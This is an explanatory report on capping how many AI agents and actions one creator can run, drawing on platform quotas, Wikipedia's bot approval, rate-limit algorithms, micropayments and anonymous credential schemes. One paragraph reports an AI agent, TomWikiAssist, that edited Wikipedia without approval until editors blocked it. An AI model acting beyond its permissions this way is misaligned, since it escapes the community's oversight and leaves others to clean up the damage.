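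Google's daily quota depends on the edition a customer buys. An organisation with 100 Plus licences can create 1,000 agents a day, and because the quota is pooled, one employee could create them all and reach the personal limit of 1,000 on the first day. Ten employees who each reached that limit could fill the application instance. This matters less inside a company, where an administrator knows who the users are, than it would on a public platform.

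Telegram caps the number of bots a person can have at one time. When someone reaches the cap, the app should offer a Premium subscription or, if they already have one, a link for deleting a bot, according to Telegram's *Managed bots*. That page mentions no waiting period before the user can replace a deleted bot. Paying doubles the cap, so it can't be a strict limit on how many bots one person should have.

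Telegram also counts bots by who owns them, not who controls them. In April 2026 it introduced bots that can manage other bots, as ForkLog reported. Only a human user's account can create a managed bot, and the bot counts toward that user's cap even if someone else's manager bot controls it. This suits a business that runs one assistant for each of 500 customers, because each assistant counts toward its customer's cap. But someone can also control 500 bots while owning only the manager bot. A platform trying to prevent coordinated voting would have to count those bots together.

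Discord also requires a developer to verify an app before it can join more than 100 servers (Discord's term for separate communities), and the owner of the development team must pass an identity check, according to Discord's *Getting Your App Verified*. A hobbyist with a bot on one server never has to show an identity document. However, a team with 75 apps could place each on 100 servers before the check applies, for 7,500 placements. Members of a development team also need two-factor authentication, which protects their accounts from theft but doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person.

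Microsoft's limits apply mostly to other companies' software. Outside platforms acting on their own authority can create up to 250 blueprints per tenant, each with up to 250 agent identities, or 62,500 identities in all. A tenant without a verified domain would reach its object quota first, because agent identities can fill only 95% of its 50,000 objects. Microsoft warns that a single outside platform can use up a tenant's entire allowance of blueprints. Microsoft exempts its own platforms and requests made on behalf of a signed-in user from the limit of 250 identities per blueprint. These exemptions suggest that the limit isn't intended to stop one person from posing as many people.

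### Approval of each bot and task on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers have long controlled bots by reviewing what each one will do. Under the English Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator creates a separate account for the bot, publicly identifies their own account, and submits a request that describes the task precisely. Other editors can comment, and members of the Bot Approvals Group, who are volunteers with technical experience, decide whether to approve the bot.

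The reviewers check whether the bot is harmless and useful, whether it wastes resources, and whether editors agree that the task should be done. They also expect the operator to be in good standing and have experience with similar work. The group usually approves a short trial first, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and fixes any mistakes. A completely new task usually needs a new approval. If neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years, the approval lapses after a week's notice.

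This review catches problems that a limit on the number of bots would miss. For example, the policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from correcting spelling, because a word that looks wrong may be part of a quotation or a name. One bot that did this badly could damage thousands of articles without breaking a cap of one bot per person. A single bot can also do a lot of work. Lsjbot had created about a million short articles across several language editions by 2013. But an operator with ten useful bots causes no harm that a cap would need to prevent.

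If reviewing each request took an hour, 10,000 requests would take five people working full time about a year. Reviewing every request may be acceptable for an encyclopedia with a modest number of bots, but it would be hard to sustain on a platform where anyone can register an agent in seconds. Such a platform would probably need to require approval only for agents with unusual reach or permissions, much as Discord does.

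Wikipedia's servers also only partly enforce the rule. An approved bot receives a "bot" flag that relaxes some technical limits, but an ordinary account can run a script without the flag. Editors have to notice the script and block the account.

Wikipedia editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had written and edited articles without approval, in March 2026. When editors questioned it, the account disclosed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. One editor stopped it by posting a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude models, and another then blocked the account. Unlike the string, which works only on agents that use Claude models, a block works on any agent that keeps using the same account. Gizmodo reported that the account was blocked indefinitely for running unapproved bot scripts.

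Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the stricter guideline on AI-written text that Wikipedia's editors adopted that month, told Reporters' Lab that an AI agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". An approval process that relies on people noticing violations can therefore leave a lot to clean up.

### Cloudflare's temporary accounts

In June, Cloudflare (2026) introduced accounts that reverse the usual order. An agent can put a working website or program online first, and a person can claim the account afterwards. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, explain that agents working in the background get stuck at login pages designed for humans and may go to another company instead. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* describes how the process works:

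1. The agent's software asks Cloudflare for a computational puzzle and solves it.
2. Cloudflare creates an account and returns an API key and a claim link.
3. The agent publishes its work, tests it and makes changes.
4. A person opens the link, signs in or creates a Cloudflare account, and completes the claim within 60 minutes. If nobody does, Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it.

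The puzzle is a chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. With the settings in Cloudflare's example, the chain has 16 million steps. Extra processors can't speed up one chain, but they can solve many chains at once, so Douceur's objection to such tests still applies.

Cloudflare therefore has other defences. It limits how fast anyone can create temporary accounts, though it gives no figure, and it may refuse requests that fail further abuse checks. Each account also has limited resources, such as one database of up to 100 MB. Willison (2026) tested the feature and pointed out that nothing limits it to AI agents, so a person or a plain script can use it too.

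Cloudflare doesn't know who a person is until they claim an account, so someone could avoid a per-person cap by leaving accounts unclaimed. Someone who managed to create 10 accounts a minute could keep 600 running by replacing each one as it expired. Cloudflare's command-line tool normally reuses an existing temporary account, but this doesn't enforce a limit, because the tool stores the account details on the user's own computer and clears them when the user logs out.

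This risk is easier to accept on a hosting service than on a social network. Temporary accounts on Cloudflare are small and don't vote on anything, although an hour is long enough to run a fraudulent login page. On a social network, the same 600 accounts could all endorse one post, and new ones could do so every hour. A social network that let agents start before anyone claimed them could hold back their votes and public posts until someone did, and refuse the claim if that person had already reached their limit.

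## Limits on what registered agents may do

After a person claims an agent, the platform still has to decide how much the agent may do. To enforce a cap on actions, the server has to count them over time, and the platform has to decide whose actions to count together.

### Counting actions over time

The simplest way to limit requests is a fixed window. The server keeps a counter for each entity it limits, such as an agent or a person, and resets it to zero at the start of every period. Each accepted request adds one, and once the counter reaches the limit, the server refuses further requests until the next period.

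Blocks counts calls in fixed windows of 60 seconds, with a separate counter for each type of call, so a user who has sent 600 messages can still list tasks 1,200 times in the same window. The security vendor Arcjet points out in *Rate-limiting algorithms compared* that a fixed window can let through twice the limit around the boundary between windows. A Blocks user could send 600 messages in the last second of one window and 600 more in the first second of the next.

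A sliding window always covers the most recent minute or hour. The exact version stores the time of each request, so a limit of 5,000 an hour can mean storing 5,000 timestamps per user. Cloudflare built a version that estimates the count from only two counters, which Desgats describes in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the server estimates 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5 requests, just under the limit.

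Cloudflare tested this on 400 million requests and found that 0.003% of the decisions were wrong. But the test used ordinary traffic, and the estimate assumes that the client spread the previous minute's requests evenly. A client that knows the method could send 50 requests in the last second of one minute and 49 in the last second of the next, for 99 in just under 60 seconds. It still couldn't send them all at once, as a fixed window would allow.

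Long rate-limit windows can also harm honest users. Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, explains that most limits at Let's Encrypt used to apply over a week. Software that kept repeating the same request could use up the whole allowance in moments, and its owner then had to wait days for another certificate.

A token bucket avoids both problems by restoring the allowance gradually. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a minute until it is full. (These tokens are only a count, unrelated to access tokens or to the text tokens that language models process.) At each request, the server takes three steps:

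1. It works out how many tokens have accumulated since the last request and adds them, up to the maximum of *b*.
2. If the bucket holds at least one token, it removes one and carries out the request.
3. If not, it refuses, and can calculate exactly when the next token will be available.

This gives a simple upper bound. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens at the start of any period and gains at most *rt* during a period of length *t*. Since each action uses one token:

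*most actions in time t = b + rt*

The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* formally proves that with a capacity of 10 and a refill rate of one a minute, an agent can act at most 10 + 60 = 70 times in an hour. It can reach 70 only if it starts the hour with a full bucket. Over a day the maximum is 10 + 1,440 = 1,450, so the initial burst hardly matters.

*b* limits bursts, while *r* limits sustained activity. Anthropic warns developers in *Rate limits* that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, which keeps the same average but allows almost no burst. A daily cap, by contrast, allows large bursts. Nylas, a company that gives agents their own email accounts, lets customers cap how many messages each agent sends in a day. In its example the cap is 200, and Nylas warns that an agent could still send all 200 within minutes. It suggests adding an hourly cap of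 50, but that check runs in the customer's own code, so it isn't an interface-enforced limit.

A server can enforce both kinds of limit by requiring a token from each of two buckets for each message. If one bucket holds up to 5 tokens and gains one a minute, and the other holds up to 50 and gains 10 an hour, an agent can send at most 5 messages at once and 290 in a day.

None of this takes much computing power. Let's Encrypt now uses an equivalent of the token bucket that stores one timestamp for each counting unit. According to Frank, the system has tracked over 30 million of these timestamps with no noticeable slowdown.

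### Refusing a request

When a server refuses a request because the client has exceeded a limit, it normally replies with HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests". *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines this response and allows it to include a "Retry-After" header that tells the client how long to wait. The standard lets each platform decide how to identify a user and count requests.

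The platform Blocks returns the success code 200 even when it refuses a request, and puts the error in the body of the reply, so a harness that checks only the status code could treat the refusal as a success.

An agent can ignore the waiting time and keep trying. The server will refuse each attempt, but sending refusals also uses resources, so the standard lets a server under attack drop the connections instead. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* warns that software that keeps making requests while over the limit may be banned.

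### One bucket per agent or one per creator

Whether a platform counts actions per agent or per creator can matter far more than which algorithm it uses. With *b* = 10 and *r* = 1 a minute, one agent can act at most 70 times in an hour. If a creator has 20 agents with separate buckets, together they can act up to 20 × 70 = 1,400 times. If all 20 share one bucket that belongs to their creator, they can act at most 70 times in total.

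Separate buckets also reward creators for replacing their agents. If every new agent starts with a full bucket, deleting an agent and registering another immediately gives the creator 10 more actions. A platform can start new buckets empty, but assigning the bucket to the creator removes the incentive, because replacing an agent doesn't refill it.

Companies apply rate limits to different units. According to its *Usage limits*, the French AI company Mistral applies them to each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's organisation, while Anthropic applies them to the whole organisation.

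| Service | Example of a limit | Counted against | What a second allowance takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nylas | 200 emails a day | Agent's email account | Another agent account |
| Mistral | Requests a second, by tier | Workspace | Probably another workspace |
| Let's Encrypt | Certificates issued | Registered domain | Buying another domain |
| GitHub | 5,000 requests an hour | User | Another user account |
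| Anthropic | 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and similar objects | Organisation | Another organisation account |

Let's Encrypt shows that a limit can be useful even if it isn't set per person. It gives away certificates without asking for contact details, so it had no reliable way to count people. It counted domains instead because, as Frank explains, they are limited and cost money. Someone with 20 domains gets 20 allowances but has to pay for every domain.

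GitHub comes closer to counting per creator. All the access tokens and apps that act for a user normally share that user's 5,000 requests an hour, so adding agents doesn't increase the total. The exception is apps that are installed on an organisation or a personal account and use the installation's own credentials. Each installation has a separate allowance of at least 5,000 requests an hour, which can grow with the number of repositories. A platform that wants a strict limit per person has to look for such exceptions, because an agent can use whichever allowance has the most requests left.

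### Sharing an allowance among agents

The simplest way to share a creator's allowance is first come, first served, but then one faulty agent can use it all. If an agent gets stuck and repeats a request every second, it empties a shared bucket of 10 tokens in about 10 seconds. After that, one new token arrives each minute, and the faulty agent will usually take it because it sends requests more often than the other 19.

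Faults like this are common. The payment company Stripe rejected millions of requests in a single month in 2017, many of them from runaway test scripts, according to Tarjan's *Scaling your API with rate limiters*. At Let's Encrypt, nearly half of all attempts to get certificates come from clients that fail repeatedly, often because a domain has expired. The service now counts an account's consecutive failures for each domain and pauses its requests for domains that keep failing. A platform could similarly pause one failing agent without suspending its creator's other agents.

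Sharing a limit can also cause problems when no agent is faulty. DigitalOcean gives each team an allowance of text tokens for each model it uses, and all the team's agents share it, so a busy research agent could leave a customer-service agent unable to answer. On GitHub, an app with a higher limit of 15,000 requests an hour can make 10,000 requests for a user and leave none for that user's personal access tokens.

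Equal fixed shares protect every agent, but they waste capacity. If 20 agents split a refill rate of one token a minute, each can act only once every 20 minutes, even when the other 19 are idle. Fair queuing avoids this waste by taking waiting requests from each agent in turn and skipping idle agents. It suits only requests that don't need an immediate answer.

A second limit, applied to each agent, is probably the best compromise. Suppose every agent also has its own bucket, which holds 3 tokens and gains one every four minutes. The creator's agents can still act at most 70 times an hour in total, but no single agent can act more than 18 times. A faulty agent therefore leaves at least 52 actions for the others.

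Anthropic similarly lets customers limit how much each workspace uses. In its example, an organisation may send 40,000 text tokens a minute to a model and limits one workspace to 30,000. The other workspaces can use the remaining 10,000, plus whatever the first leaves unused. The workspace limits can add up to more than the organisation's total, because that total still applies.

When several agents hit a shared limit at once, they may all wait the same length of time and then hit it again. Stripe's *Rate limits* advises developers to lengthen the wait after each failure and add a random delay.

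### Limits on simultaneous tasks

A rate limit restricts how often tasks start, but not how long they run. If an agent with the same 10-token bucket starts tasks that take six hours each, it could have 10 + 360 = 370 running at once. A concurrency limit prevents this by counting tasks in progress. The server adds one when a task starts, subtracts one when it ends, and refuses or delays new tasks while the count is at the maximum. It also needs to subtract one when a task crashes, or crashed tasks would gradually use up the agent's allowance.

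Stripe normally allows each account 50 requests in progress at once. If each request takes a tenth of a second, an account could make 500 a second within that limit, so Stripe also has a rate limit of 100 requests a second. Tarjan reports that before Stripe limited simultaneous requests, users regularly overloaded its most resource-intensive functions. The new limit solved the problem, although it rejected only 12,000 requests in the month when the rate limit rejected millions.

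On Blocks, the company or developer that provides an agent limits how many tasks it handles at once. By default, each running copy of an agent handles one task at a time, and up to 10 more can wait. The limit keeps callers from overloading an agent but doesn't restrict the provider, who can allow unlimited tasks or run more copies.

Anthropic also limits how quickly usage can grow. Each minute, an organisation's usage of a model can exceed its recent peak only by a fixed amount. On a social platform, a similar limit per creator would slow down someone who activated 1,000 idle agents at once.

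### Weights for reading, posting and paying

A server can require more tokens for some actions than for others. If reading uses one token and posting uses five, the 70 tokens in the earlier example allow 70 reads, 14 posts or some mixture of the two.

GitHub limits API requests with a point system. Most requests to read data use one point, and most requests to change it use five. Users have 900 points a minute for each API endpoint, enough for 900 reads or 180 changes. GitHub also generally limits users to 80 new pieces of content a minute and 500 an hour, including anything they post through the website.

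Cloudflare lets a website decide how much each request counts toward a rate limit. According to Cloudflare's *Request rate*, the website's server attaches a score between 1 and 1,000,000 to each response, and Cloudflare acts when the total for the period exceeds a maximum. Because the score arrives with the response, a single high-scoring request can exceed the limit before Cloudflare counts it.

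Weights based on how much computing an action uses understate some harms. A vote uses almost none, but 500 votes can put a product at the top of a list. A platform worried about manipulation should base a vote's weight on its influence instead.

Payments need a limit on their total value as well as their number. Stripe lets a business create at most 15 payouts a second, compared with 25 requests a second for most other functions. This protects Stripe's servers, but a faulty agent could still empty an account with one large payout. To limit the loss, the server has to subtract each payment from a budget. Anthropic does this for model use, with a maximum of $500 a month on its Start tier.

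### Permissions by type of action

Some actions may be too risky to allow even once, so a platform can ban agents from taking them. The server checks whether an agent may take a type of action before counting the action against any limit. Unlike a per-agent allowance, a ban doesn't weaken as the number of agents grows, because 20 agents that can't vote still cast no votes.

HUMAN Security's *Manage AI agent permissions* describes a tool that lets websites set separate permissions for six types of action: reading content, engaging with users or content, creating accounts, logging in, changing account details and buying. A shop could let an agent read product pages and log in but not change a customer's password or check out. Sites can also limit how many requests an agent makes per minute during a session. These controls apply only to agents that HUMAN Security recognises, and the company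 gives its lowest trust rating to those that are easy to impersonate.

Permissions can also depend on whom an action affects. Nylas customers can block their agents from emailing certain addresses or domains. Before sending a message, the server checks every recipient, including BCC recipients, and rejects the message if any of them is blocked.

Platforms also have to decide what happens when the checking system fails. Tarjan recommends letting requests through, so that a bug in the rate limiter doesn't take down the whole service. That makes sense for a limit that protects capacity, but for votes or payments it would be safer to refuse them, because an attacker could do lasting damage during a short failure. Nylas takes this stricter approach with its rules on recipients.

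### Charging for each action

A price can also limit actions. x402, the payment protocol that AgentKit works with, lets a server charge for each request, and Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* describes its small payments as a way to limit rates. Polygon's *How it works* sets out the usual sequence:

1. The agent requests something from a server.
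2. The server replies with the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and its payment terms.
3. The agent's software prepares a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment, or has a payment service called a facilitator do so, and one of them settles it on a blockchain.
5. The server returns what the agent requested, along with a receipt.

To pay through x402, an agent needs money but no account or API key, according to Cloudflare's *x402*. Coinbase's *How it works* explains that sellers can charge a fixed price, charge for actual use up to a maximum the buyer authorises, or settle a batch of payments later.

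If a platform charges for each action, splitting work among more agents doesn't make it cheaper. At one cent per action, a creator with $100 can take 10,000 actions, whether with one agent or 1,000. The platform can therefore limit total activity without knowing which agents belong to the same person. As with deposits, however, a rich creator can do far more than a poor one.

Creators can use budgets to protect themselves from faulty agents. Cloudflare has announced wallets that let an account's owner limit how much each agent can spend. An agent with a $5 budget would stop after 500 one-cent actions. But a creator who wants more actions can raise the budget, so the platform can't rely on it to cap the number of actions.

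Even a tiny fee can stop an activity that earns very little each time. Suppose one in 100,000 spam messages leads to a $50 profit. The average message then earns 0.05 cents, so a fee of 0.1 cents would make the spam unprofitable. A small fee is less likely to stop vote manipulation, because a small number of votes can be worth a lot. At one cent each, 500 votes cost $5, which is trivial to a seller who expects a top ranking to bring in $10,000.

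World objects to relying on payment alone. HackerNoon's *How World's AgentKit Is Building the Identity Layer* quotes an engineer at the World Foundation as saying, "One person could run thousands of agents that all pay small fees." *World ID's Agent Kit offers proof of human backing for AI bots* (2026) reports that Erik Reppel, who founded x402 at Coinbase, also treats identity as a separate need from payment.

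The objection is more serious for some harms than for others. If thousands of paying agents overload a server, their fees can help pay for more capacity, but if they decide a vote, the platform keeps the few dollars it earns and the honest voters aren't compensated.

A platform could make large campaigns more expensive by charging each wallet more for each successive action. If the first action costs one cent, the second two cents and so on, 1,000 actions from one wallet cost $5,005. But someone who spreads them over 100 wallets, with 10 actions each, pays only $55. A rising price therefore works only if the platform can tell which wallets belong to the same person.

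## Counting per person without learning who the person is

A platform can recognise that several agents or payment wallets belong to one person without knowing who that person is. But Cloudflare argues in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (April 2026) that a system for controlling access to websites cannot be decentralised, anonymous and accountable all at once; it can have only two of these properties.

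The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so people can visit a site without giving a name, and anyone the site blocks can return with a new account. Logging in through a service such as Google makes visitors accountable, but it shows that service which sites they use. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that provides both anonymity and accountability for the same party. It thinks combining them probably requires governance, meaning rules about who may vouch for visitors and a way to enforce those rules.

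Cloudflare doesn't prove that decentralisation, anonymity and accountability conflict, and the tradeoff is mild for a single platform. The platform has little need to be decentralised, because it already controls registration and can choose one issuer to vouch for people. It can also hold an anonymous person accountable by refusing all of their agents after an offence, though not by taking them to court.

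### Blind signatures and Privacy Pass

Most anonymous counting builds on the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in 1982 for digital payments. A blind signature lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. In the RSA version, which uses a common signature method, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by *n*.

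1. The person's browser picks a random number *m*, which will become the token, and another random number *r* to disguise it. It sends the issuer *m* × *r^e*.
2. The issuer checks that the person qualifies and raises what it received to the power *d*. The result is *m^d* × *r*.
3. The browser divides by *r*, which leaves *m^d*, the issuer's signature on *m*.
4. The browser later gives a website *m* and *m^d*. The site raises the signature to the power *e* and accepts the token if the result is *m*.

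An example with small numbers shows why the issuer can't recognise the token. Let *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2. The issuer receives 7 and returns 28. The browser divides this by *r* to get 14, and gives the site 5 and 14. The site calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, so the signature is valid. The issuer has a record of 7 and 28 but never saw 5 or 14. Any other token could also have produced 7 with a different value of *r*, so the record fits every token equally well. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits and hash the random number before signing it.

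Privacy Pass is a standard for using such tokens on the web. It was developed in 2018 to spare users of Tor, a network that hides their network addresses, constant CAPTCHAs, according to Mozilla's *PACT* (2026). One party checks something about the user, an issuer signs the tokens, and each website decides which issuers to trust. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' network addresses. So far, issuers vouch only that a user has solved a puzzle or has a genuine device, as Porcelli points out, and one person can own many devices.

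If an issuer did check for distinct people, a platform could use Privacy Pass to cap actions per person. The issuer would give each person 50 tokens a day for all their agents, and the platform would require one token per action. The tokens can also be restricted to one purpose. *Anonymous credentials*, a primer from April 2026, describes doing this with a text label, such as a site's name and a date, that the user attaches to a token when requesting it. The issuer never sees the label, and the user can't change it afterwards.

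### Why a platform can't take tokens back

Suppose someone receives 100 tokens and uses two of them to post spam. The platform can't cancel the other 98 because it can't tell which they are. The slides for the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* explain that a site can't tell whether a set of tokens came from one person or from several. The issuer can't identify the remaining tokens either, because it signed them without seeing them.

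The issuer could change its signing key, but this would cancel everyone's tokens. It could also issue smaller batches that expire sooner. If people received 4 tokens an hour instead of 100 a day, a spammer would have at most 3 left after the first offence, though they could collect another 4 the next hour unless the issuer learned about the spam. Each browser would have to contact the issuer 24 times a day. Frequent refills also weaken privacy, because an issuer that compares records with a site can match the times of refills and visits to narrow down who visited.

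### Repeated use of one credential

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) were meant to reduce the number of refills. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, describe a credential that a person obtains once and can then use a fixed number of times, without anyone being able to link the uses. Each use includes a tag:

*tag = H(context) ÷ (secret + i)*

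The secret belongs to the credential, and *i* is a counter that starts at 0 and rises by one with each use. The context is a public label, such as "forum.example, 5 December", which *H* converts into a point on the elliptic curve used for the calculation. The person's software also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag comes from a valid credential and that *i* is below the limit, without revealing anything else.

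If the limit is five, each credential has only five valid tags in a given context. A sixth use has to repeat one of them, and the server refuses it because that tag is already on its list. When the date in the context changes, the same credential produces five new tags that look unrelated to the old ones, so the allowance resets every day without the person having to return to the issuer.

With a limit of one, the tag works as a nullifier, a value that repeats if the same person enrols twice in one context but reveals nothing else. The context should include the site's name so that sites can't track a person by comparing nullifiers. AgentBook allows this kind of tracking because it gives every site the same anonymous ID for a person.

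A platform that allows five agents per person could enforce the limit in two ways. If it asks for a different nullifier for each agent, nobody can register a sixth, but the platform can't tell which agents belong together, so one person's five agents can all vote for the same post. If it asks for the same nullifier each time and stores it with every agent, it can also count their votes once, give them a shared rate limit and suspend them together. The platform knows which agents have the same creator, but still not who that creator is. For a social network or a review site, that loss of privacy seems worthwhile.

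Each person must have only one secret. Someone who obtains a second credential with a new secret can produce new nullifiers, and the platform will count that person twice. An issuer that replaces lost credentials has to restore the old secret or make the person wait until the next epoch for a new one.

ARC doesn't solve the problem of the remaining 98 tokens, because the server can lower the limit for everyone but not for one anonymous offender. On 22 July the IETF working group decided to stop developing ARC, according to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). The group had not found an attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable even if someone had a powerful quantum computer.

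The group's concern applies to tags that sites collect now, because a site could store them and later use a quantum computer to work out which came from the same person. To prevent this, IETF's *Late binding with PQ unlinkability* (2026) proposes calculating the tags from a random polynomial. The work would then grow in proportion to the limit instead of its logarithm, so raising the limit from 10 to 1,000 would make the work about 100 times greater, compared with about three times in the original design. The limit would also cover all contexts together, so the allowance would no longer reset each day.

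### Credits that a platform can withhold

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) do let a platform reduce one person's allowance. The token contains a balance, and Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, explain how someone can spend part of it and receive anonymous change:

1. The platform issues a token worth, say, 100 credits. The person's software chooses a random serial number for it, which the platform can't see.
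2. To take an action that costs 5 credits, the software reveals the serial number and proves that the token holds at least 5 credits. It doesn't reveal the balance.
3. The platform checks that nobody has used the serial number before. It then signs a new token for the remaining 95 credits, without seeing the balance or the new serial number.

Schlesinger and Katz call the serial number a nullifier. Each token has a different one, so it can reveal an attempt to spend the same token twice but not whether the same person has enrolled twice.

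The platform can adjust the balance during each exchange. Mozilla describes raising it for visitors who behave well, lowering it for those who don't, and refusing to return a new token at all. If someone's first action is obvious spam, the platform can withhold the new token, so that person loses the remaining 95 credits without the platform learning who they are.

This works only if the platform notices the spam before it returns the change. If another user reports the message an hour later, the spammer already has a new token that the platform can't link to the old one. A platform could hold back the change for an hour, but honest agents with only one token would then have to wait an hour between actions. For votes and reviews, where manipulation often becomes visible only later, a stored nullifier is more useful because the platform can use it to find the person's other agents.

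Copying an ACT token to 1,000 agents doesn't multiply the balance. As soon as one agent spends the token, the other 999 copies stop working, and only that agent receives the change. Agents that share a balance therefore have to take turns. If each exchange takes a tenth of a second, they can act at most 10 times a second in total, however many there are.

ACT should also avoid the objection that ended work on ARC, because its unlinkability doesn't depend on a problem that a quantum computer could solve. However, it is still a proposal, not an agreed standard.

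### What happens with many issuers

A platform needs some reason to give a stranger the first 100 credits. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would let organisations that already know people vouch for them. For example, a VPN company could vouch for its subscribers, or a website for users with a verified phone number. Mozilla began sketching PACT in May with Cloudflare, the Chrome browser's developers and others.

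The organisation gives the person's browser a few single-use endorsements. When the person visits a new site, the browser exchanges one for a credential with an adjustable balance (ACT is the leading candidate). The exchange proves that an organisation the site trusts has vouched for the visitor, but hides which one. Otherwise the site would learn where else the person has an account, and a list of several such accounts could be enough to identify them.

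PACT lets any organisation offer endorsements and each site choose which to accept, with the aim of being decentralised, anonymous and accountable at once. The clearest drawback is a looser limit. According to *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), which sets out the protocol work behind PACT, an abuser who holds *E* endorsements and can make *X* requests before losing a credential can make *X* × *E* requests in total. With 20 requests per credential and 12 endorsements, that is 240. As with personhood credentials, each extra organisation that a site accepts can raise this total.

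Hiding which organisation vouched for a person also has drawbacks. A site can't give more credits to someone with a passport check than to someone with a free email account, because the difference would reveal the organisation. Mozilla explains that everyone therefore has to start with an allowance suited to the weakest check the site accepts. The site also can't easily see which organisation is vouching for abusers. Mozilla proposes combining encrypted reports into a score for each organisation, but the July architecture draft contains only a placeholder for this.

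Cloudflare's choice of two properties is therefore better seen as a matter of degree. A news site that wants to slow down crawlers can accept dozens of organisations, even if some people then get several allowances. A platform that wants at most five agents per person should accept very few organisations, ideally only one.

*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) also describes a way to use existing digital identity documents as endorsements, by deriving a nullifier from a secret in the document and the current epoch. Porcelli objects that this nullifier doesn't depend on the site, so different sites can recognise the same visitor unless that person visits only one site per epoch. Including the site in the calculation would solve this, but current identity wallets don't support it.

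### The Clear Human Web

The Clear Human Web, which Porcelli last revised on 31 October, is a design for sites that admit only visitors a person vouches for, plus any declared crawlers the site chooses to allow. It relies on the European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that holds identity data from an EU member state. Each state must issue identity data unique to the person, so the design needs no new register or iris scans.

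Once per epoch, the person's browser collects tokens:

1. The browser asks an issuer for a refill.
2. The issuer asks the wallet to prove that it holds valid identity data, and to provide a pseudonym for use with this issuer. It doesn't ask for a name or date of birth.
3. The issuer checks the proof and looks up how many refills the pseudonym has had in this epoch.
4. If the pseudonym is entitled to a refill, the issuer blind-signs *k* tokens.

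Visiting a site doesn't involve the wallet or the issuer:

1. The site asks for a token and lists the issuers it accepts.
2. The browser sends an unused token. The site checks the signature and confirms that it hasn't received that token before.
3. The site opens a session of limited length. The visitor can read pages without spending more tokens, up to a rate limit.

The epoch ends when the issuer replaces its signing key, which makes all the old tokens worthless.

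The number of sessions that one person can open on one site in an epoch therefore has a simple upper bound:

*sessions ≤ the sum of k over all the issuers that the site accepts*

Suppose a site accepts two issuers, one with *k* = 3 and the other with *k* = 2. A person can open at most 3 + 2 = 5 sessions. If each lasts 10 minutes and allows 60 pages a minute, the person can fetch at most 5 × 10 × 60 = 3,000 pages per epoch.

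In practice, *k* would have to be much larger. A token works once at every participating site, but if a browser uses the same token at several sites, those sites can link the visits. A browser that protects privacy therefore uses each token only once. Someone who visits 200 sites in an epoch would then need 200 tokens, and could use them all on one site. With the same session limits, that allows 120,000 pages. The protection against crawlers is much weaker than in the small example, unless people accept less privacy or sites shorten their sessions.

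The bound also depends on every accepted issuer being honest. An issuer that skips the identity check or signs extra tokens breaks the limit on each site that trusts it, until that site removes it from its list.

The second condition is that each person has only one pseudonym at each issuer, and current wallets don't enforce this. The specifications require wallets to let people hold several pseudonyms with the same organisation and delete them. Someone who creates 10 pseudonyms at each of the two issuers can open 50 sessions instead of 5, and fetch 30,000 pages. A person with several wallets also gets several pseudonyms. For now, *k* limits each pseudonym rather than each person, so the design doesn't stop a determined Sybil attack.

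An issuer could instead try to recognise the identity data itself, which looks the same each time a wallet presents it. But Porcelli notes that this relies on a privacy flaw, which wallet designers want to remove by giving each wallet many copies of the data and using each copy once. A better solution is a wallet that limits how many pseudonyms a person can have. The EU's technical framework keeps this as a requirement, though the current design doesn't support it.

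A platform for agents could adapt the design by requiring one token for each registration instead of each session. In the small example, a person with one pseudonym at each issuer could then register five agents per epoch. But the platform couldn't tell which agents belonged to the same person, or stop a banned creator from registering more with their remaining tokens. Porcelli acknowledges that a site must be able to recognise and refuse visitors who comment, edit or vote. In Porcelli's ideal version, the wallet would create one pseudonym per person for each site and epoch, without tokens or an issuer. This pseudonym is essentially a nullifier, but the published proof systems for EU wallets don't include one.

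### Delegated agents and rented tokens

The Clear Human Web doesn't require the visitor to be human. If a person gives an agent some of their tokens, the site receives the same random numbers and signatures as it would from the person. Porcelli allows this deliberately. The agent draws on its user's allowance and can use it all up. If the agent exceeds a session's rate limit and the site ends the session, the user loses a token too.

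PACT would treat delegated agents similarly. When an agent breaks a site's rules, the site can lower the balance of the user's credential, so the user bears the consequences without revealing who they are. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that a site can't tell from the credential alone whether the user or the agent sent a request, though the request's timing or content may reveal that it was the agent.

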